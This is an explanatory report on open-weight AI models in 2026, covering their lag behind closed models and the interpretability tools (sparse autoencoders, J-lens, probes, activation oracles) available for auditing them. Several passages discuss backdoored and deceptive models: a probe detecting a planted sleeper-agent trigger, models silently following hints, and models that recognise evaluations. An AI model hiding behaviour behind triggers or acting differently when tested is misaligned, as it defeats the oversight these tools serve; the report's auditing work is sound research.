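Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the overall ranking by the evaluation company Vals AI, only Fable 5 did better than K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol came below it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). K3 also beat both models in a ranking of web interface coding based on people's preferences. It did worse in mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 got only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, where some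 closed models scored close to 90%. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government testing institutes also found it well behind the newest closed models at cyberattack tasks. A single rank therefore can't describe K3's performance, which is at the frontier on some tasks and months behind on others.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max with open weights. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the model's launch to 2 August and the release of the weights to within a week of that. The downloadable version handles only text, while the one Alibaba hosts also accepts images and video, so someone who studies the download is studying a slightly different product.

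By early December 2026, no open-weight model clearly larger than K3 had followed it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the successor in the same three-trillion-parameter class as K3. On 4 December, Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reported that another Chinese company, MiniMax, had launched M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters. MiniMax says 66 billion of them are active per token. Constantin (2026), in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, had reported in July that the company intended to open the model. Even if MiniMax publishes the weights, M4 will be slightly smaller than K3.

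### Why size is a poor measure

DeepSeek-V3 and its successor DeepSeek-V3.2, released about a year apart, have the same number of parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the older model 133 points and the newer one 146 on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 13-point difference is larger than the eight points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the DeepSeek models' margins of error do not overlap. Since the size did not change, the gain came from better training.

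Small models also catch up with much larger ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. It scored 144.9 in February 2026, level with the company's Qwen3-Max from the previous September. Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, nearly thirty times as many. Its score is very uncertain (the range is 140 to 159), so Qwen3-Max may be the better model.

The amount of computation used in training is somewhat more informative. A common approximation is:

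training computation ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama but took about a twelfth of the computation to train.

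The formula also includes the amount of training data, which a parameter count leaves out. Llama was trained on about 39 tokens for each parameter it uses, and K2 on about 475. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that this ratio grew by a factor of 3.1 a year among open-weight models from 2022 to 2025.

Computation alone does not determine a model's capability either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3.2, yet the two models score within a point of each other. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to change this conclusion. Training computation also doesn't reflect how well the developer chose the data or how much the model writes out before answering.

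So the best available measure is performance on many different tasks, ideally ones whose questions the developers have never seen. The index is meant to measure this, but averaging the results into one number hides unevenness like K3's.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI also uses the index to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, which averaged four months over the period.

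The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. The researchers recalculated the index many times using random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous, because a model can pass even if it scores lower in 95% of them. It also means that noisier scores produce a shorter lag. When the researchers instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to six months.

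Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, shows how the two tests differ. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5). It had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro by the stricter test, but it very probably had by the looser one, because the gap of about two points is well within the margin of error.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its own figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the figure compares open-weight models only with the closed models on sale.

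The evidence for the first reason is fairly good. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Other estimates mostly fall between these:

- The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. This concerns one model, tested in April 2026.
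- Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten, as The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.
- Epoch AI's own later work found six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

K3 came out after the period that Epoch AI's general estimate covers. In his long review *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was six months behind, and at least four. That is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with the measurements. Four months is best read as the low end, and six to eight is more likely on tasks that developers have not prepared for.

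Mowshowitz also argues that months are "denser" than they used to be, which applies to every figure here. If closed models improve faster than before, a six-month lag now means a bigger difference in ability than it did in 2024. Measuring the gap in index points avoids this problem. That gap averaged eight points in early 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

### Downloads, copies and hosts

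The extent to which people use open-weight models is much harder to establish. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. That September, Alibaba claimed more than 600 million downloads for its open models, mainly the Qwen family, and over 170,000 derivatives (versions that others have retrained or otherwise modified). Both download totals come from the companies, cover many models of different sizes, and are now more than a year old.

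Downloads are also an unreliable measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time, while a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people. Download counts are therefore biased towards small models that individuals and test scripts fetch repeatedly, and are a poor guide to the use of something like K3. The count of derivatives has a similar flaw. Many are just compressed copies, some of the others may never have been used, and models that companies retrain privately aren't counted.

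Most people could not run K3 even if they downloaded it. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 5.56 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about seventy data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. NVIDIA says in a guide to running the slightly smaller Qwen3.8-Max that it also needs data-centre hardware. For models this large, "open" mostly means that any company with enough chips can offer them.

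The public can sometimes use a model on the day its weights are released, or even earlier. OpenAI arranged for Amazon, Fireworks, Together AI and others to offer its open-weight gpt-oss models on the day it released them in August 2025. Moonshot offered K3 on its own service from the day it announced the model, eleven days before it published the weights, and was already working with hosting partners before publication. But the date a host first offers a model is not enough to tell how many people use the host's version, or whether the host has compressed the model in a way that changes its behaviour.

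Individuals get similar abilities later, through smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. This may be the most useful figure on spread because it reflects what people can do at home and doesn't depend on counting files, although it again relies on benchmarks.

Publishing weights also can't be undone. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. No government could do the same with K3, because copies are already on other people's machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when a model has dangerous capabilities. Some open-weight models now have such capabilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox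 browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

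## Finding out which tools exist for a released model

An open-weight model comes with all its weights but no tools for interpreting them. The most widely published tools are sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for activations and transcoders for feed-forward layers. Researchers have to train them separately for each model, and usually for each layer. A full suite covers every layer.

The quickest place to check is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that lists public releases and lets visitors browse many of them online. Its list includes models from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but no Kimi model. The directory for SAELens, a software library, has more detail. Its page for *qwen3.5-27b*, Decode Research's release for an Alibaba model, lists each layer's SAE separately, with 81,920 features in each. This detail is useful because a tool listed under a model's name may cover only one layer out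 of sixty.

### Four suites compared

The table combines a comparison from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) with details from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) and Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists Llama Scope's licence. A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests.

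| Suite | Models | Largest | Layers and positions | Version | Training text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | All layers: residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders | Base | SlimPajama (public) | Apache 2.0 for the transcoders |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 in five sizes | 27 billion | All layers: the same four, plus some tools that span layers | Both | Private pretraining text; chats for the tuned versions | CC-BY-4.0 |
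| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 35 billion, 3 billion used per token | All layers: residual stream only | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B | Private pretraining text | Qwen's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs (June 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 8 billion, but only 4 billion in full | All layers of the two smaller models: residual stream, attention output, MLP output. First nine layers of the 8B: residual stream | Instruction-tuned | FineWeb-Edu (public) | Not stated |

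For the SAEs in the last row, He and colleagues wrote that they would release the weights "in the coming months", so anyone planning to use these SAEs should first check that the files are available.

Google and Alibaba trained their suites of tools on private text, so outsiders can use the tools but can't repeat the training or check whether a feature missing from the tools was also missing from the text. He et al. give reproducibility as one reason for using a public dataset.

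Google's suite has looser licence terms than the Gemma models, but Alibaba's has tighter terms than the Qwen3 models, which are mostly under the permissive Apache licence. In the suite's model card, Alibaba prohibits using the tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", and reserves the right to interpret that rule. Yet *Qwen-Scope* promotes the suite as a set of development tools, and one of its examples suppresses a feature to stop a model from unexpectedly switching to Chinese. A company that wanted to do the same in a product would need legal advice.

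Individuals have also published suites. Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, describes SAEs for all 60 layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. They contain about 2.6 million features, and Kruger selected and labelled 3,000 of them. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, but its maker trained it only on programming text, so it may represent other subjects poorly. Such volunteers may become more important. Google DeepMind's team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, and the Gemma 4 SAEs on Neuronpedia's list are the work of an individual researcher, David Chanin.

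### Months of delay and a widening ratio

The delay between a model and its tools varies a great deal:

| Model | Model released | Full suite released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2024 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |
| Qwen3.5-27B and 35B-A3B | February 2026 | May 2026 | Under 3 months |

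The dates for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 come from their technical reports. Qwen's release notes date the two Qwen3.5 models to 24 February, so Qwen3's successor had been out for about three months when the tools for Qwen3 appeared. Partial tools can arrive sooner. According to the model card for *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, someone had published an SAE for one layer of Qwen3.5-9B by March 2026.

These delays understate how long tools take to appear after a model's release, because the table includes only models that eventually got a suite. Kimi K2, for example, has been available since July 2025 and still isn't on Neuronpedia's list.

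The second measure is a coverage ratio, which divides the size of the largest open-weight model by the size of the largest one with a full public suite. With Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it is:

2,780 billion ÷ 35 billion ≈ 79

The ratio was about 39 in December 2025, when the largest models were Kimi K2 and Gemma 3 27B. It was about 46 in May 2026, after DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen-Scope. K3 raised it to 79 in July, and no larger suite has lowered it since.

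Stricter and looser definitions of a full suite give quite different ratios. If a suite must also cover attention and feed-forward outputs, the largest covered model is Gemma 3 27B and the ratio is 103. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes tools for a larger model, but Neuronpedia lists only one SAE for the 70B model. Counting that as a suite would give a ratio of 40. The ratio also compares total parameters, but K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters per token, about four times as many as the dense Gemma 3 27B.

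Alibaba's tool suite covers models only up to 35 billion parameters. The company has the weights and training data of every Qwen3.5 model, including one with 397 billion parameters, so lack of access doesn't explain the gap.

### Why a tool may not fit a related model

*Qwen-Scope* describes each of its SAEs as a set of features for one layer of one model. An SAE for Qwen3-1.7B takes vectors of 2,048 numbers, so it can't process Qwen3-8B's vectors, which have 4,096. Even when two models have vectors of the same length, separate training runs generally put the same concept in different directions.

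Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model are much closer, since the tuned version started as a copy of the base. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies Google's SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B directly to the tuned version. It cites two 2024 studies that found such transfers work well, one of them on this model. Qwen likewise calls the practice reasonable in most situations. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base SAEs on the tuned models' replies to users.

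This is good evidence that a base SAE can reconstruct most of a tuned model's activity, but weaker evidence that it represents what tuning added. If instruction tuning created a rare new feature, such as one for recognising a test, a base SAE would have no entry for it, and the resulting error might barely affect an average over millions of tokens. An auditor looking for the effects of tuning therefore has more reason to want SAEs trained on the tuned model.

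The problem is worse for derivatives, which other developers have retrained for purposes the tool's makers didn't anticipate. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a reasoning model built from Llama 3.1 8B, and the Llama Scope team trained a separate set of SAEs for it. If a derivative has no tools of its own, researchers can test the base model's SAE by replacing the derivative's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the derivative predicts text. A large drop in accuracy rules the SAE out, but a small one doesn't show that the SAE has captured the new behaviour.

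Quantized copies store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The rounding shifts every activation slightly, which can change which SAE features are active. Alibaba's SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features, so a small shift can replace one with another. There is little public evidence on how often this happens. A user can test it by running the original and the copy on the same texts and comparing the active features.

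### Expert routing

Newer designs pose a different problem because some quantities that the tools read no longer exist in the same form. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that in a mixture of experts, the experts that the router does not select contribute nothing to the layer's output.

SAEs on the residual stream can still work for mixture-of-experts models, since each mixture-of-experts layer adds one vector to the stream. *Qwen-Scope* covers two such models and provides wider SAEs for them to capture finer distinctions. Transcoders are harder to apply. A single transcoder would have to imitate every expert, as well as the jumps in output that can occur when two experts have almost equal scores and a tiny change in the token's vector swaps one for the other. Researchers could train one transcoder for each expert, but an average routed expert in K3 handles only 16 ÷ 896, or 1.8%,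 of tokens, so giving each transcoder a million tokens would mean running about 56 million through the model.

K3 compresses the vectors it sends to its routed experts, so a researcher also has to account for the compression when relating a routed expert's neuron to the residual stream.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) proposes labelling whole experts instead of features. Across 12 models, it found experts that perform tasks as narrow as completing genomic acronyms, and it argues that most experts are consistent enough for a short description. This could save a lot of work, because K3 has 82,432 routed experts, while a large SAE suite has millions of features. The researchers lacked the memory to test DeepSeek-V3, but they expect the result to hold for models of that size. *RouterInterp* (2026) still treats specialisation as a hypothesis about why mixture-of-experts models perform well.

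### Attention without a record of who read whom

Methods for tracing circuits rely on the proportions that a standard attention head assigns to earlier tokens. McDougall and colleagues point out that if researchers hold these proportions fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features become linear, which makes them much easier to follow.

Kimi Delta Attention, the cheaper version that K3 uses in most of its layers, has no such list. Its running summary is a matrix called the state, which it updates at each token. The layer first fades the old state, at different rates for different parts. It then looks up what the faded state holds under the new token's key and corrects it towards the new value:

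new state = faded state + strength × key × (new value − value found under that key)

In a simplified case, the state is a single number, every key equals 1, and "river" has left 0.8 in the state. At the next token, the layer keeps 90% of this, or 0.72. The new value is 0.2 and the strength is 0.5, so the state becomes 0.72 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.72) = 0.46. Of this, 0.36 came from "river" and 0.10 from the new token. A researcher can separate these contributions with a record of every step, but not from 0.46 alone.

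In principle, researchers could reconstruct something like the missing proportions by holding the keys, fading rates and strengths fixed. Some could be negative, and they would not have to add up to one. Existing circuit tools would need new code to do this, and a text of a million tokens would require a very long record.

SAEs on the residual stream avoid most of this work because they decompose the result of attention, not the steps that produced it. Qwen3.5 also uses a form of linear attention in most of its layers, and Alibaba still trained SAEs on every layer of four Qwen3.5 models. Linear attention is therefore a bigger obstacle to explaining how information moved between tokens than to identifying what information is present.

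### Attention Residuals and the missing running sum

Attention Residuals, another part of K3's design, affect the residual stream itself. In a standard transformer, the input to layer l is the embedding e plus the output δ of every earlier layer:

input = e + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₗ₋₁

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains why Moonshot changed this. The sum tends to grow with depth, so any one layer's share of it shrinks. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the replacement:

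input = α₀e + α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂ + … + αₗ₋₁δₗ₋₁

The weights α are positive and add up to one. Each layer calculates them by comparing its own learned query with the earlier outputs, so they vary by layer and token. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the benefit as making each earlier output "individually addressable", so that layer 30 can retrieve the output of layer 3.

Attention Residuals remove the shared running total that most interpretability tools read. Suppose three early outputs contribute 4, 1 and −2 along a direction that stands for "river", and nothing else affects it. In a standard transformer, every later layer receives their sum, 3. With Attention Residuals, layer 20 might give them weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 and receive −1.25, while layer 30 uses 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and receives 3.55. An SAE at layer 20 would miss the concept, even though layer 30 receives it and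 no layer in between added it. Finding nothing at one layer is therefore even weaker evidence that a concept is absent than it would be in a standard transformer.

Attention Residuals also change how interventions work. In a standard transformer, a vector added to the residual stream at layer 12 stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. With Attention Residuals, a vector added to layer 12's input affects later layers only through layer 12's output. To make the change last, the researcher has to alter a stored output, and each later layer will give it a different weight.

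Another version groups layers into blocks so that there are fewer quantities to track. It adds outputs normally within a block and applies the weights only to the embedding, the finished blocks and the current partial sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes an 80-billion-parameter model, reports using blocks of four transformer layers. The design's adoption in November suggests that it is spreading beyond Moonshot, but Neuronpedia lists no tools for either company's models.

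### Adapting tools to several streams

Researchers have made more progress with DeepSeek-V4, which changes the residual stream in another way. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes replacing the single stream with several parallel ones. Each layer reads a combination of them, writes back to them and mixes them using a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not naturally extend to this design. Its researchers trained and released a small multi-stream model, then disabled and restored individual streams to see what each one did.

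*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined the 284-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It found that layers use the residual streams selectively and that the mixing step leaves the streams nearly unchanged. If so, researchers may be able to treat each one much like an ordinary residual stream, at least over short stretches of the model.

*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents software from Neuronpedia that can read or change a model at 34 standard points, including in models with several streams. It can run the Jacobian lens, a method for translating internal states into words, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash about seven times as fast as a common alternative. Neuronpedia also reports that circuit-tracer, Anthropic's open-source software, now accepts any model in a widely used library if the user writes a short mapping. The user still needs transcoders for that model.

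The published lens for V4-Flash shows what such an adaptation involves. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts*, the best version treats the router's choices and the mixing between streams as fixed. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it means the lens can't show how a change in the internal state would have sent the token to different experts. The fit also used only 25 prompts of up to 128 tokens. The lens doesn't replace a full suite of tools, but it is a useful start on a model eight times the size of any that has one.

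### What a full suite costs

For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B took, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters for the second suite. The ten Gemma 3 models it covers have about 89 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than eleven times as many parameters as the models.

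Much of that size comes from duplication. Google provides at least four SAEs for each position in each layer, with different numbers of features, because users need different levels of detail. Cross-layer transcoders need the most parameters, because their features can write to every later layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen3-8B with 32,768 features in each of 36 layers. It has 36 matrices to read from the layers and 666 to write to them, which comes to about 94 billion parameters for a model with 8 billion. They made each training step 2.9 times as fast by skipping inactive features. McDougall and colleagues built cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models.

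A basic suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes far less compute to train. He et al. trained theirs on 14 Nvidia H20 chips, using 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. Alibaba's widest SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B have about 26 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than the model itself.

Scaling that last design up to K3 gives a rough estimate of the compute and storage its missing suite would need. SAEs with 64 features for every number in K3's 7,168-number vectors would have about 6.6 billion parameters per layer, or 612 billion over 93 layers. That is 24 times as many as for Qwen3-30B-A3B, although K3 is 91 times as large as that model. Training the SAEs on 5 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the estimate for training Kimi K2. Storing the activations would take 6.7 petabytes, a small fraction of what Google used.

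These figures are for one SAE per layer, with each layer's input treated as if it were an ordinary residual stream. Even so, they suggest a company able to train K3 could afford a basic suite for it. A university group would struggle, because the 14 chips He and colleagues used could not hold K3's weights at 16 bits per parameter.

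## Reading an internal state in words

Several methods that don't need a suite of SAEs can turn a single activation into something a person can read. The computation they require ranges from one multiplication per entry in the vector to training two language models. The method that trains two models produces whole paragraphs, which are much harder to check.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, ran the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B. A good continuation depends on the animal being a spider, but the word "spider" isn't in the prompt. After each of the model's 34 layers, the residual stream at the last token, "has", is a vector of 2,560 numbers. The table shows what each method would return for that vector, roughly in order of the resources each method requires.

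| Method | Preparation | Output for the vector at "has" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples and a quick fit | One probability, such as that the text implies a spider |
| Logit lens | None | A ranked list of tokens |
| J-lens | Calculations on 10 to 1,000 short passages | A ranked list of tokens |
| Activation oracle | About a million training examples | An answer to a typed question |
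| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models, trained together | Four or five short passages of description |

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates whether an activation carries a particular piece of information. For a yes-or-no property, the formula is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, then fits w and b so that p is close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones. In the example above, the positive texts would imply a spider and the negative ones other animals. If w · h + b came to 3 for the activation at "has", the probe would return a probability of about 95%.

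A simpler version subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one and uses the difference as w. Anthropic researchers used this version to detect the 2024 trigger in the company's closed code-writing models. Their examples paired a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no". Barez and colleagues report that a triggered prompt scored higher than an untriggered one along the resulting direction more than 99% of the time, even though the examples contained neither the trigger nor any bad code. The Anthropic researchers' explanation was that the two kinds of prompt produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them. Bad behaviour that nobody planted may be harder to detect.

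Probes answer only the questions that someone thought to ask. They can also pick up on the wrong thing, and a spider probe might simply respond to the word "webs". Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is there, which is the decoding standard. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can remove the part of the activation that lies along w:

new h = h − ((w · h) ÷ (w · w)) × w

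If removing the information from the internal state changes the model's answer, that is evidence that the model uses it, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If the answer stays the same, the model may have another copy of the information.

### The logit lens and the J-lens

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes the matrix that normally converts the finished vector into a score for every token, called the unembedding matrix or W_U, and applies it to the vector from an earlier layer:

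logit lens scores = W_U · norm(h)

The "norm" is the rescaling that the model always does before this step. The result is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In the Gemma example, the lower layers gave ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens works badly in earlier layers because later layers also change the directions the model uses to represent things. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as the vector (2, 0), but the unembedding matrix takes the score for "been" from the first number and the score for "spider" from the second. The logit lens would then give "been" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. If the later layers swap the two numbers, the correct scores are 0 for "been" and 2 for "spider".

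The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector for a tiny increase in one number of the earlier vector. The researchers average these tables over many passages:

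J = average of (change in final vector at token t′ ÷ change in layer's vector at token t), for all t′ at or after t

J-lens scores = W_U · norm(J · h)

In the two-number example, J would swap the numbers and put "spider" on top. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

The other difference is that J includes effects on later tokens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan", but a model looks up his sport there because it may help predict a later token. The review attributes most of the J-lens's advantage on benchmarks to including these later effects.

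With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared in Gemma at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The J-lens picked up the unspoken step about five layers before the logit lens did.

An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction. It is therefore better at predicting the output but worse at showing the intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of Mars that didn't name the planet, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". According to the review, a fitted correction learns whatever usually follows from a concept, including conclusions the model has not yet reached. A tiny change to the activation is too small to set off the processing that leads to those conclusions,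 so the slopes mostly reflect what the activation already represents.

### The "global workspace" study

A word that appears in a readout might not affect the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly an activation points along the J-lens directions for two words, then exchanging the two amounts and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

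Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" direction already contains some "eight". It is good evidence that the model uses these states on many two-step questions.

The study claims more broadly that the J-lens directions work like the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory. In that theory, the brain broadcasts a small part of its activity to many specialised processes, and people can report only that part. In Sonnet 4.5, the part of a concept's vector that a few J-lens directions could reconstruct accounted for only 6 or 7% of the vector's variance. Yet swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest of the vector did so 5% of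 the time.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state while it processed a question about a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the workspace in humans. The study itself takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

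The Spanish result is also a warning for auditors, because it shows that some computations bypass the directions the J-lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues found a clearer case in text with fixed-width lines. The model broke its lines in about the right place, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout and the model answered 46. The information had been available all along, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

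The J-lens has other limitations. It covers only concepts with a single-token name, so "blackmail" shows up as fragments such as "black". Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of a model. It also produces a list of words without showing how they relate, so "spider" and "legs" could come from a question about spiders' legs or a story about a spider on someone's leg.

The lens's great advantage for open-weight models is that fitting it takes little data and compute. Anthropic used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, but ten were enough to beat the other two lenses. The reviewer's team replicated several of the experiments on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 passages. They also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips, although they did little to check the result. That model is eleven times the size of the largest one with a full SAE suite.

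The evidence from open-weight models is weaker than the evidence from Claude. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so those results don't rule out the sceptic's objection. A reader reported in a comment on the review that they had tested a published lens on Qwen2.5-7B models that silently followed hints. As a detector, the lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.690, a gap too small to pass the test the reader had set in advance. The reviewer considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses, but less clearly useful for confirming them.

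### Asking questions about an activation

A longer description requires something that can produce sentences, such as the model itself. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, inserts an activation into a new prompt designed to make the model describe it. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the activation replaces the model's state at the question mark. This needs no training, but the model has never processed a prompt with an inserted activation before, so its output can be distorted.

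LatentQA trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the model's activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and the correct answer. In one example, the prompt asks the assistant to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The copy receives an activation from that prompt and learns to answer a question about how the assistant will respond. Researchers know the correct answer because they wrote the prompt.

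Activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three parts of the standard recipe: the LatentQA conversations, a set of yes-or-no tasks, and practice at predicting the text before or after an activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training took 10 hours on an H100 chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper also covers Gemma 2 9B, another open-weight model, and Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model. An oracle trained on a model's activations can also be applied to retrained versions of that model, which an auditor is more likely to need it for.

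*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a typical use. The researchers gave an oracle an activation from the model and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They compared the oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment" instead of using a written answer. They also asked the question with the options reversed, because an oracle may favour the last option.

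An oracle can give the right answer even when that answer isn't in the activation it reads. If someone asked an oracle for Gemma which animal the vector at "has" concerned, it might answer "a spider". But the oracle might have recovered only the phrase "spins webs" from the vector and then worked out the animal itself, even if Gemma hadn't yet done so. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes oracles hard to evaluate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work showing that existing benchmarks for such methods can be solved from the conversation, without any activations.

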